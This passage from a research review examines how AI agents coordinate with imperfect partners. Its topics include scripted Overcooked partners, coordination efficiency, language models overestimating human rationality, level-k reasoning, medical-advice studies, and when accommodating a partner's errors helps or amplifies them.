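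Jing and colleagues tested agents that are supposed to adapt by reading the record of play so far, without further training. Algorithm Distillation learns from records of other agents improving over many games, and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict an expert's next move from such a record. Both trained with partners that had themselves learned the game, then met the scripted cooks for the first time. Averaging the published results over six familiar kitchens gives:

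| Scripted partner | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes little alone | −3.5 | −3.7 | −1.0 |
| Keeps to its own area | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Follows a fixed sequence | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Does what seems most useful | 27.4 | 27.0 | 25.6 |

Replacing the weakest partner with the strongest raises the score by about 30 points, while changing the agent always shifts it by less than 3. In four of the kitchens, the strongest partner scored between 35 and 40 points with a teammate that moved at random. An agent can therefore get a respectable average almost entirely because of its partner. The trained agents also showed no clear improvement across 100 games with the same partner, and larger models and longer records helped only a little.

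In one kitchen, the trained agents lost 18 and 23 points with the least able partner, while an agent moving at random lost none, so the trained agents were making things worse. In four other kitchens, they scored zero with that partner. These zeros are harder to interpret, because the agents may have missed a chance to score, or it may be that no agent could have scored with such a partner.

### Measuring against what the partner makes possible

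*ConventionPlay* introduces a measure that separates these two cases. Coordination efficiency divides the agent's score by the best score that any agent could achieve with the same partner:

$$\eta(\pi_A, \pi_P) = \frac{V(\pi_A, \pi_P)}{\max_{\pi} V(\pi, \pi_P)}.$$

The denominator is the score that the best response to that partner would get. Suppose the highest possible scores in the earlier illustration are 200 with the skilled partner and 40 with the weak one. The fast agent achieves 90% of the possible score with the skilled partner and 25% with the weak one, an average of 57.5%. The careful agent achieves 75% and 90%, an average of 82.5%. With equal numbers of each partner, the fast agent scores slightly more points, but the careful agent comes much closer, on average, to the best score possible with each partner.

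The researchers compare their partners to people who speak different sets of languages. Each adaptive partner in their tests had learned to follow only some of the conventions, and the measure judges an agent against the best convention in that set. An agent therefore isn't penalized for failing to reach a convention its partner can't follow.

In one test, two players had to meet at one of several landmarks worth different amounts. The ConventionPlay agent achieved 88.8% efficiency with adaptive partners, compared with 74.2% to 81.1% for three alternatives. In a repeated matching game with unequal payoffs, it achieved 75.2%, compared with 59.1% to 65.4% for the alternatives. Its advantage was small or absent when all the conventions were worth the same. When paired with a copy of itself in the unequal matching game, it achieved 60.4%, which was worse than the alternatives.

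Efficiency is easiest to calculate for scripted partners, because researchers can find the best response to them by search or design. For a human partner, researchers would have to find the best possible agent for that person, who would probably be learning in the meantime. The ratio is also meaningless if the best possible score is zero or negative. For adaptive partners, the measure counts only conventions they already know, so an agent could score 100% with someone who would have learned a better convention from a short explanation.

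### Do scores with proxies predict scores with people?

Researchers rarely test directly whether proxies play like people, as Simmons and colleagues point out. The Hanabi proxies were checked indirectly, in several ways. They played well with models trained only to imitate people. In two-player games, they predicted the recorded player's move 63% of the time, slightly less often than the imitation models did, and the person's move was among their top four choices 95% of the time. They also gave hints about as often as people did, and had a similar amount of information about the cards they played.

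These checks mostly concern ordinary play by skilled players. They don't measure how often a proxy makes the same mistakes as people, which CSSLab did measure for the worst blunders in chess. The designers acknowledge that the ultimate test is for people to play with the proxies.

Results from Carroll and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues suggest that proxies in Overcooked are better at ranking agents than at predicting their scores. But Ahmad and colleagues compared the same two methods in all five kitchens, so their proxy's correct rankings are closer to one successful prediction than to five.

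Simmons and colleagues' planned study of the landing game would be a stronger test. It includes four types of agent, which can be ranked in 24 ways, so a ranking from simulation would match the human ranking by chance only about 4% of the time. Participants will also play alone, so the researchers can compare how each person performs with and without each agent.

Tests with people also need a careful choice of agents and participants. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* recruited people aged 19 to 72 online and gave them a tutorial first. For each method, participants were randomly assigned one of eight separately trained agents, so one lucky training run couldn't decide the result. Human proxies are often less varied than real participants. In 2026, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* still used the model cloned from human play that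 came with the original Overcooked software. Carroll and colleagues had removed the weakest pairs from the recordings used to train it.

*Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) recommends simulated people for quick screening and real participants for any system close to deployment. It warns that simulations based on language models probably understate people's biases, tiredness, emotions and variety. Those are common reasons for mistakes, so simulated partners may be least accurate when the agent's handling of an error matters most.

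A proxy's ranking of agents could also be correct only for the kind of people it copies. In the earlier illustration, skilled partners score 30 points more with the fast agent, while weak partners score 26 points more with the careful one. A proxy trained on games between skilled players would rank the fast agent higher, so anyone choosing an assistant for beginners would need to test it with beginners.

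## Do language models expect too much of people?

Many of the agents that now work with people are built on language models. These models are trained on large amounts of human writing, which describes all sorts of human mistakes. But writers and editors correct many of their own errors before anyone else reads the text, which could lead a model to overestimate people. Liu, Geng and colleagues suggested this explanation in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), after comparing models' predictions with what people had done.

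### Predicting choices between gambles

Suppose someone can choose between $5 for certain and a 60% chance of $10. The gamble pays $6 on average, so a person who always maximises expected value takes it. Many people prefer the certain $5. Psychologists have collected thousands of such choices, so researchers can check how well a language model predicts people's decisions without building a simulated environment.

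Liu and colleagues used a public dataset of 13,006 problems of this kind, in which at least 15 people had answered each problem five times. They excluded problems with hidden probabilities or no feedback, leaving 9,831. They asked models to predict one participant's choice, estimate the share of participants who chose each option, and make the choice themselves as a simulated participant.

The results depended on whether the model reasoned before answering. When GPT-4o answered at once, its predictions were noisy, with a correlation of 0.48 with people's choices and only 0.28 with the rule of choosing the higher expected value. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether. With step-by-step reasoning, the predictions moved a little closer to people and a great deal closer to the rule:

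| Model, reasoning step by step | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the expected-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | | 0.48 |

The other two tasks gave similar results. When GPT-4o made the choices itself, its correlation with the rule was 0.90. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

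By another measure, the average squared error against people's choices, reasoning made predictions worse for three of the four models tested with and without it, and better only for GPT-4o. Part of the increase in error comes from the set-up, in which a reasoning model gave one definite answer per problem, while people were often divided.

### Inferring what someone wants

Liu and colleagues then reversed the task, showing models a person's choice and asking what it revealed about that person's preferences. Someone who takes one candy and leaves two others probably likes that candy a lot, but taking the only candy on offer reveals very little. The models compared 47 such choices in pairs, and the researchers combined the answers into a ranking from weakest to strongest evidence of a preference.

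In an earlier experiment by Jern and colleagues, people ranked the same choices almost exactly as a rational observer would if that observer assumed the chooser was also rational, apart from some noise (correlation 0.98). When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its rankings had a correlation of 0.95 with the rational observer's and 0.97 with people's. When electric shocks replaced the candies, so that the chooser was picking the least bad option, GPT-4o's rankings were again closer to people's (0.87) than to the rational observer's (0.74).

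So the models were poor at predicting what people do but very good at predicting what people conclude about each other. Liu and colleagues think this is why a model's portrayal of people can seem realistic. Human judges also overestimate how rational others are, and may not notice when a model does the same. An agent that draws the same conclusions in a kitchen will assume that a cook who makes a mistake intended the result.

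### What newer models choose for themselves

The models in that study date from 2024. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave three new pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The models fell into two groups. Those trained to reason, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the expected-value rule, while the correlations for conversational models were below 0.5. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused the difference.

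None of the leading models resembled people much. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, at 0.42. People's correlation with the rule was only 0.14, but the researchers had picked gambles where people were likely to depart from it. When the models saw a list of past payoffs instead of stated probabilities, their choices became more like people's, though the change was small for most of the reasoning models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that models that think before answering maximise expected gains unless told otherwise.

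These newer results concern the models' own choices. They are some evidence that a reasoning model asked to play a person will play one who is too rational, but a model that maximises expected value itself can still have learned that people don't. Manning and Horton's instructions to GPT-4o seem to have drawn out some of this knowledge.

### Guessing lower than people, or guessing too low?

News reports in late 2025 that chatbots overestimate people drew on *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had five models play the game of guessing a fraction of the average, in 16 versions taken from earlier experiments. Each model received a description of its opponents, such as first-year economics students, and answered 50 times per version. In most comparisons, the models guessed lower than the people in the original experiments had. The researchers conclude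 that models see their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do.

But people in these games usually guess too high to win, so a guess below theirs may be a good one. If the other $n-1$ players average $m$ and the target is a fraction $p$ of everyone's average, the guess that hits the target exactly is

$$x = \frac{p(n-1)m}{n-p}.$$

The table applies this to four of the versions, each with 18 players.

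| Opponents and fraction | People's average | Winning guess | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Nagel's students, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.0 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Economics students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory audience, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.4 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

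Eighteen of the 20 model averages are below people's average, but only 11 are below the winning guess. The other nine are above it, as if the model expected too little of its opponents. Only Llama 4 Maverick guessed too low every time. The other four models all guessed too high against the economics students.

The models also changed their guesses depending on how their opponents were described. With a fraction of two-thirds, Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 8.5 on average against people described as having done well on a test of careful thinking and 27.9 against people described as having done badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average guess rose from 0.4 to 24.9. An agent this sensitive to a description of its partner needs the description to be accurate.

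These guesses are also hard to read as predictions because the instructions told each model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills and intelligence. A guess of 22 might therefore be either the model's best reply to students or its impression of a student. A test that scores each guess against what real people chose, as *BehaviorBench* (2026) does with records of human play, would be easier to interpret.

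Other results also count against a general tendency to reason too deeply. In the two-player version, where zero is a safe guess against any opponent, the models guessed between 18.7 and 26.0 on average against students. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* found that agents playing the guessing game with each other took between zero and one step of reasoning, fewer than people do. In *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026), people and models divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, each won by whoever visited it more, and people did better. More than 200 people entered, and human entries took all ten top places in each of three tournaments, including one with as many entries from models as from people. The models' plans were simpler and more alike than people's.

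People's expectations of the model also matter. According to *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people guess lower when they play against language models than against other people. A model that has learned how people treat each other may therefore mispredict how they will treat it. In Dagaev and colleagues' tournament, however, entrants hardly changed their plans when language models joined.

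### When the belief is right and the action is wrong

An agent can know what its partner will do and still respond badly. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) separated prediction from response in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* by recording what a model wrote about its opponent before moving, and then the move it made.

One study used games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different action. In one game, players request between 50 and 70 points and get a large bonus for requesting exactly two less than the other player. A level-0 player requests 70, level 1 requests 68, level 2 requests 66, down to 50 at level 10. Four models played against simulated opponents of levels 0 to 9. In half of the experiment, the model was given a description of how deeply its opponent reasoned, and in the other half it was given only 30 of the opponent's past moves.

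With the description, Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the correct action between 71% and 93% of the time, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 41% to 54% of the time, mostly because it stopped one step short when the opponent was a deep reasoner. Accuracy at working out the depth from past moves varied widely between games, from 80% or more in the game above to less than 3% in a bargaining game, even when those moves contained little noise.

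The failure most relevant to weak partners came with level-0 opponents. After seeing the past moves, the models correctly predicted what such an opponent would do. One step of reasoning would then have given the best reply, but they took several, as if the opponent were cleverer than they had just predicted. They usually identified a level-9 opponent correctly too, but in 64 of 80 trials they then made the level-0 move.

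Asking a model what it expects of a person isn't enough to find out how it will treat them. A designer would need to check both whether the prediction is accurate and whether the model's action is a good response to it. Having the model write down the opponent's reasoning may help. All four models were more accurate in trials where they explicitly considered what the opponent expected of them, although those trials may have been easier.

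### Do models adjust as a game goes on?

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that a language model picks a depth of reasoning to suit the type of game and then keeps it. The main evidence comes from a game in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Each token put into a shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so each contribution benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off than keeping the tokens. People typically start by giving about half. In the human data Teo used, contributions then fell by 0.91 tokens a round.

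Teo ran Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes under 360 combinations of settings. Average contributions rose slightly over the rounds at every size, and contributions didn't fall as fast as people's did under any combination. When Teo told the largest model what the others gave on average, it contributed about half a token more for each extra token from them, much as people do. But it showed no sign of responding to the others this way over the course of the game, and it didn't contribute less in the final round, even when told it was the last.

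Contributions measure reasoning depth only indirectly, since people may give less because they feel let down. If people in this game adjust as Nagel's players did, Teo's models lack a starting point that moves with experience, rather than a reasoning depth that changes.

The models were also small and old, with at most 32 billion parameters, and Teo notes that more capable ones do stop cooperating in the last round. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) found some change in reasoning levels even in models from 2024. They estimated the levels of six models from 15 payoff-table games of 30 rounds each. All six estimates rose when the models could see the earlier rounds, from 0.66 to 1.46 for DeepSeek's chat model but only from 1.10 to 1.18 for GPT-4o. However, the estimates varied little with the opponent. Seeing past rounds seemed to make the models reason more, but not to fit their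 reasoning to the particular player.

### Two agents that both step aside

An agent with a fixed depth of theory of mind coordinates poorly when its partner's depth doesn't suit its own. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a game of 15 rounds. In each round, two agents each choose A or B and earn 5 points if their choices differ, so the maximum is 75 points.

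Suppose both agents have just chosen A. A level-0 agent assumes that its partner will choose A again, so it switches to B. A level-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. A level-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Two level-0 agents therefore keep switching together forever, and two level-1 agents both stay with A forever. A level-0 agent and a level-2 agent also collide, because both switch. The agents succeed only when their levels are exactly one apart.

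Mu and colleagues built such agents from Llama 3.3 70B and started them in a failed round. When each agent could remember only the last round, pairs one level apart scored 75 and all other pairs scored 0. In a simple Overcooked kitchen, well-matched pairs finished an order in 44 to 51 steps on average, while the others took 84 to 100, where 100 means they never finished. This supports the earlier suggestion that an agent should aim to be one step ahead of its partner, and means that too much reasoning can hurt performance as much as too little.

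The adaptive agent estimates the partner's level during play. It predicts the partner's next move for each level from 0 to 2 and weights the levels by their past accuracy, much as TALENTS weights styles of play. It then picks a level at random in proportion to the weights and chooses a suitable reply to the move predicted for that level. A second version always uses the level with the fewest wrong predictions so far.

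With fixed partners, both versions scored between 70 and 75 in the two-choice game. But two copies of the second version scored 0 when paired, because they kept adjusting to each other in the same way at the same time. The randomness in the first version usually broke this deadlock, and its copies averaged 64 to 68.

The method treats every unexpected action as evidence of how deeply a partner reasons. When Mu and colleagues paired it with a simple planning program and with an agent trained in a population, it mostly classed them as level 0, which was reasonable because neither modelled its partner. It would probably also assign a cook who wrongly thinks the pot is full to whichever level predicted the same trip. Across a mixed set of partners in Overcooked, the adaptive agents finished in 48 to 49 steps, about the same as the population-trained agent. Depth also mattered less in a three-choice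 game that had more random agents and left two good replies to most partner choices. Mu and colleagues didn't test human partners, but people are noisy and many tasks have several workable plans, so matching depths may help less with people than it did in these experiments.

### A strong model that follows a weak one

Agents that can talk don't have to guess each other's next move, but they still have to agree on what they are talking about. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two language models the same six-by-six maze, with about half the squares hidden from each. The models had to tell each other what they could see and agree on every move. They scored 1 if they reached the goal, and otherwise their score depended on how much of the way they got.

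Nearly all of the 32 models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone, even when the lone model had to combine the two partial maps. Some pairs failed because they interpreted notation differently. In one conversation, the first agent gave positions as row and column, the second read them as column and row, and neither noticed because the coordinates of the start and goal were the same in either order.

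When one model was stronger than the other, their score depended on which spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 opened, it set out a coordinate system, described its map and requested the missing squares. When it spoke second, it partly copied GPT-4.1 mini's looser style and planned only a move or two ahead, even though it was capable of better and could veto any bad move.

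Davidson and colleagues then swapped models partway through. A single opening message from o3 greatly improved the work of two weak models, even though o3 had seen only half the maze and couldn't have given away the route. o3 helped less the later it joined the conversation. Unlike models that followed their partner's lead, Grok 3 mini challenged wrong moves and rechecked the map, and it kept most of its performance with weaker partners.

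All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and programs written by the latest models have since coordinated well with unfamiliar partners in OvercookedV2. But those programs came from strong models, whereas a person asking for help usually speaks first and may not know what information the assistant needs.

### When the weaker partner is a person

The clearest evidence comes from medical advice. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford tested 1,298 people on ten written scenarios. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual source.

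When the models were given the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. These people did no better than those who had no model.

Participants often left out details that a doctor would have asked about, and when a model mentioned a relevant condition, they frequently left it out of their final answers. To fix these problems, the assistant would have to ask for missing details and make important suggestions hard to overlook; better medical knowledge would not be enough. The study didn't measure what the models expected of their users, so it can't show that they overestimated them. But a model that answers an incomplete question as if it were complete relies on the user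 much as the agent that waits for a cook to fetch the onion relies on the cook.

Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their conversations didn't predict where people would fail. You would expect this if a model playing a person is too rational and too good at passing on what it knows. Developers who test assistants only on simulated users may therefore miss problems that real users would have.

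Making simulated users more random is unlikely to solve the problem. Teo found that raising a model's randomness widened its choices around one typical answer, whereas people's choices came from several different ways of thinking. Combining models with different settings worked better, raising the relative spread of choices from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the 0.200 found in people. But a similar spread doesn't guarantee the same mistakes. Developers have to compare simulated and real patients on the same scenarios to learn whether they forget to mention the same symptoms.

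## When does accommodating an error help, and when does it amplify the error?

Accommodation means choosing actions that suit a partner's error without trying to correct it. An agent that expects the cook to forget the onion, and so makes the soup alone, is accommodating. The chess engine that steered the game towards positions its weak partner could handle was also accommodating. Leaving the error uncorrected does no harm in some situations and a great deal in others.

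### When nothing beats a best response

Suppose the partner follows a fixed policy $\sigma$ and the agent knows what it is. By definition, the best response then does at least as well as any other policy $\pi$:

$$V(BR(\sigma), \sigma) \ge V(\pi, \sigma).$$

With the earlier payoffs of 8 or 1 for the ambitious action and 4 for the safe one, an agent whose partner will always succeed 30% of the time should play safe in every round, because the ambitious action averages only 3.1. Teaching the partner and setting a good example can't do better, because they are policies too, and no policy changes this partner's success rate.

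This argument holds only if the agent's estimate of the partner's success rate is close enough to the truth. If the partner actually succeeds 90% of the time, playing safe gives up an average of 3.3 points a round. Small errors in the estimate often do no harm, however. The agent plays safe whenever its estimate is below 3/7 (about 43%), so it still chooses correctly if it estimates 30% for a partner who succeeds 40% of the time.

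For accommodation to help, the partner's behaviour also has to stay the same whatever the agent does. Suppose the partner succeeds 30% of the time but would improve to 90% after three rounds of trying. Over ten rounds, an agent that always plays safe earns 40 points. An agent that always takes the ambitious action averages 3.1 points per round for the first three rounds and 7.3 per round for the other seven, for a total of 60.4. Playing safe is the best response to the partner's current behaviour, but it prevents the practice that would make the partner reliable.

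Finally, the agent's score has to include every outcome we care about. An agent that earns points only for today's soup loses no points by doing all the cooking itself, even if its partner has to cook alone tomorrow.

### Matching an error or offsetting it

In a group, people who adjust to someone's error also adjust to each other. Economists call actions strategic complements if one person doing more of something gives others a reason to do more of it too, and strategic substitutes if it gives them a reason to do less. Two cooks in a narrow, ring-shaped kitchen have to walk the same way round, so if one takes the long way, the other should too. Their choices of direction are complements. When they divide up the jobs, their efforts on each job are substitutes, so if one fetches too many dishes, the other should fetch more onions instead.

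*Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1985) and *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1989) study economies in which some people forecast well and others badly. The good forecasters anticipate what the bad ones will do and respond in their own interest. They move towards the error when they gain by matching others' actions, which gives the bad forecasters a disproportionately large effect on the overall result. When they gain by offsetting others' actions, they move against the error and cancel part of it.

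A simple example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a share $s$ of a group errs by an amount $e$, and everyone else's best response is to choose $b$ times the group's average error, $A$. Then

$$A = se + (1-s)bA, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = \frac{se}{1-(1-s)b}.$$

A positive $b$ means that it pays to match, and a negative $b$ that it pays to offset.

| | What the others do when half the group errs | Average error when half the group errs | Average error when one in ten errs |
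|---|---|---|---|
| Matching ($b = 0.8$) | Err by 0.67e | 0.83e | 0.36e |
| No adjustment ($b = 0$) | Nothing | 0.50e | 0.10e |
| Offsetting ($b = -0.8$) | Go 0.29e the other way | 0.36e | 0.06e |

When group members match each other's actions, mistakes by one member in ten affect the group as much as mistakes by half the members do when the others offset them. Bomfim (2000), in *Heterogeneous Forecasts and Aggregate Dynamics*, found a similar effect in a simulated economy. When matching was important enough, a small minority who forecast by a rule of thumb made changes in output last longer than their share of the population would suggest.

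Matching an error can still be right. Suppose two people carrying a table should both hold it at a certain height. Their shared penalty is the square of each person's distance from that height, plus twice the square of the difference between them, because a tilted table is hard to carry. If the partner holds it $e$ too low and the agent stays at the right height, the penalty is $3e^2$. The agent does best by going two-thirds of the way down to the partner's height, which reduces the penalty to $1.67e^2$ but raises the pair's average error from $0.5e$ to $0.83e$, as in the table above.

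The adjustment also gives the partner less reason to change. If the agent stays at the right height, a partner who corrects the error removes the whole penalty of $3e^2$. Once the agent has moved down, a partner who moves alone can reduce the penalty by at most $0.93e^2$. An agent that considers only the immediate penalty would miss this effect.

### Experiments with prices

Fehr and Tyran (2007), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, tested the difference with 76 students in groups of four. In each of 30 periods, every player chose a price from 1 to 30, and the price that earned the most depended on the average price of the other three. In one version of the game, the best price rose with that average, so players had to match, while in the other it fell, so they had to offset. Both versions had the same equilibrium, the same earnings at equilibrium and the same loss of earnings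 for misjudging the average by a given amount.

Midway through, the experimenters halved the game's money supply, which lowered the average equilibrium price from 25 to 12.5. Everyone received new earnings tables before choosing again. If all the players had been rational and had expected the others to be, they would have moved to the new equilibrium at once.

In the first period after the change, prices in groups that had to offset averaged 1.17 below the new equilibrium, a difference that was not statistically significant. Prices in groups that had to match averaged 6.6 above it and remained significantly too high for eight periods.

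The players also stated what average price they expected, and their own prices were close to the best response to it, so the problem was mostly in their expectations. Just after the change, players who had to offset expected an average price 0.9 above the equilibrium, compared with 8.0 for those who had to match. The latter kept expecting prices near the old one, partly because they had grown used to it and partly because the tables stated earnings in a currency that lost value as prices rose, which made high prices look more profitable than they were.

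In the same paper's simulations, groups of four players who all expected the last average price to continue took until the twelfth period to adjust fully in both versions. When a rational player replaced one of the four, groups whose players had to offset one another adjusted by the third period, while groups whose players had to match one another still took until the eleventh. By this reasoning, one competent agent could quickly correct a team that has to divide up jobs, but would make little difference to a team whose members all have to do the same thing.

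The simulations assume that the same number of people reason badly in both versions, but in the experiment the numbers differed. After the change, 49% of players who had to offset had rational expectations, compared with 26% of those who had to match. Fehr and Tyran suggest that matching makes a bad forecasting habit harder to notice and less costly. In one case they calculate, three of the four players expect the old price to continue, and one of those three misjudges the average by 2 if the group has to match and by 17 if it has to offset. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

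Errors in a matching game can also become permanent. *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* (Fehr and Tyran, 2005) describes a game with two stable outcomes, one better for everyone. When the tables stated earnings in the misleading currency, groups settled on the worse outcome. Several players tried to lead their group to the better one by setting very low prices, but this was expensive and they gave up. Almost everyone found the better outcome when they played with computers that chose rationally, so the players could learn, but they had little reason to when the other people in their group behaved much as they did.

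These players earned money individually, so applying the results to a team with a shared score is an inference. The table-carrying example suggests that a shared score doesn't remove the problem, because a teammate who matches an error still reduces the penalty for continuing it.

### Partners who are still learning

Someone arranging a new desk may try several layouts before finding one they like. A robot that assumes they already know what they want will treat each layout they try as a preference and may put everything back the way they first had it.

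Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, 2019) studied this with the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error. The bandit is a row of slot machines, or "arms", that pay out at different unknown rates. In each round, the person asks for an arm, the robot decides which arm to pull, and only the person sees the payout. The robot can therefore learn which arm is good only from what the person asks for.

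Suppose the first arm gives 0.5 points on average and the person knows it. The second gives one point 80% of the time, but the person tries it once and gets nothing. A person who always chooses the arm that has looked best so far goes back to the first. If the robot pulls the arm the person has requested most often, it soon settles on the first arm too. Neither tries the second arm again, so the team loses an average of 0.3 points in every later round. Chan and colleagues prove that such a pair can get stuck this way.

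That robot would have worked well with a person who knew the best arm and only slipped occasionally, because slips average out over time. A learner's mistakes don't average out, because each choice affects what the person finds out next. Chan and colleagues prove that a different robot can solve the problem by trying every arm from time to time, less and less often, and otherwise pulling the one the person has asked for most. The team eventually settles on the best arm, provided that the person asks for the arm with the best average to date more often than any other.

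They then trained robots to help five kinds of simulated learner choose among four arms over 50 rounds. Some robots had the right model of how their partner learned, while others assumed that the partner already knew the best arm and sometimes chose another by mistake. The table shows how many points the robot added or took away compared with the learner acting alone.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot with the right model | Robot that ignores learning |
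|---|---|---|
| Best arm so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Same arm after a win, another after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each arm as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Arms that have done well or might do well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| By a nearly optimal rule | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Assistance that ignored the person's learning was worse than no assistance in four of the five cases. It was also worse in almost every case when the person and the robot took turns, or when the robot chose each round whether to act or let the person act. Even the right model didn't help the nearly optimal learner, which had little room to improve. The robot's training was also imperfect.

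The person who stayed with an arm after a win and switched after a loss was a poor learner alone, but the robot helped them most. Their next request always showed whether the last pull had won, so the robot could track the results and plan better than they could. How much a robot can help therefore depends on both how good the partner is and what their behaviour reveals.

When the robot could choose whether to act, the best strategy it found had three stages. It first pulled different arms so that the person could learn about them, then let the person choose while it watched, and finally pulled the arm that seemed best. The first stage was almost the opposite of accommodation, since it gave the person experience they might not have sought. All these learners were simulated, and robots trained for the wrong kind of learner often did harm too, so a designer would need to know how real people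 learn in the task.

### Present accuracy or later learning?

Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, calculate when it is worth accepting worse results now so that a person can learn. In their main example, an algorithm decides which medical tests a doctor sees, and the doctor estimates a patient's risk by giving each result a weight. If $a_i$ is the correct weight for test $i$ and $h_i$ is the doctor's, the expected squared error of the estimate is

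$$\sum_{i \text{ hidden}} a_i^2 + \sum_{i \text{ shown}} (a_i - h_i)^2.$$

Hiding a test from the doctor loses its information, but showing it adds an error if the doctor gives it the wrong weight. If the correct weight is positive, showing the test helps only when the doctor's weight is above zero and less than twice the correct weight.

| Test | Correct weight | Doctor's weight | Error if hidden | Error if shown |
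|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.0900 | 0.2500 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |

For one patient, the algorithm should hide the first test from the doctor, even though it is the most informative. The error is then 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 if the doctor sees all three tests.

Now suppose the doctor learns the correct weight of a test by using it once. If the algorithm keeps hiding the first test, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one. If it shows all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero from then on. Hiding the test gives a lower total error after two patients (0.1825 against 0.2525), but showing all three gives a lower total after three patients (0.2525 against 0.2725). So accommodating the doctor's misunderstanding is better only if the doctor and the algorithm will see no more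 than two patients together.

The faster the doctor learns, the sooner showing all the tests gives better results overall. If each use of a test removed only a fifth of the doctor's remaining error, this would take eight patients. The choice also depends on how much the algorithm's designer cares about later patients. With the fast learner, showing all the tests is better if each patient counts for more than 64% as much as the one before. The same threshold applies to the chance that the doctor and the algorithm will work together on another patient.

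Noti and colleagues prove more generally that some fixed set of tests is always at least as good as any changing sequence, so the algorithm never needs to switch from easy tests to informative ones as the doctor improves. The best set becomes more informative as the designer becomes more patient or the doctor learns more efficiently. This result assumes that the doctor eventually learns to read any test they use often enough, so it wouldn't apply to a doctor who never finds out whether the estimates were right. The main analysis also assumes that the algorithm has access to the correct weights, the doctor's weights and the doctor's learning speed.

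Good information can make a decision worse if people misread it or count it twice. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) consider a doctor who doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already takes account of test results the doctor has seen, and so counts those results twice. When this double counting does more harm than the AI's new information does good, withholding the recommendation can be better. As AI becomes more capable, it eventually makes better decisions alone than the doctor makes with its help, unless the doctor learns to use its advice properly.

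### Underestimates that confirm themselves

An agent that overestimates its partner usually lowers its estimate after it relies on the partner and the partner fails. But if the agent underestimates its partner, it may do the whole job itself and never see what the partner could have done.

This can easily happen with the 3/7 threshold. Suppose an agent starts as if it had seen the partner succeed once and fail once. Its estimate of the partner's success rate, 1/2, is just above the threshold, so it takes the ambitious action. If the partner then fails, the estimate drops to 1/3 and the agent plays safe. It learns nothing more about the partner, so the estimate never changes. With a partner who succeeds 90% of the time, the agent switches permanently to the safe action after the first attempt in 10% of cases, and at some point in about 11%. It then loses 3.3 points in every remaining round.

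Overestimating the partner does much less harm here. With a partner who succeeds only 10% of the time, the ambitious action loses 2.3 points a round on average, but nine times out of ten the agent abandons it after one attempt. An underestimate may also become true, because a partner with nothing to do gets no practice.

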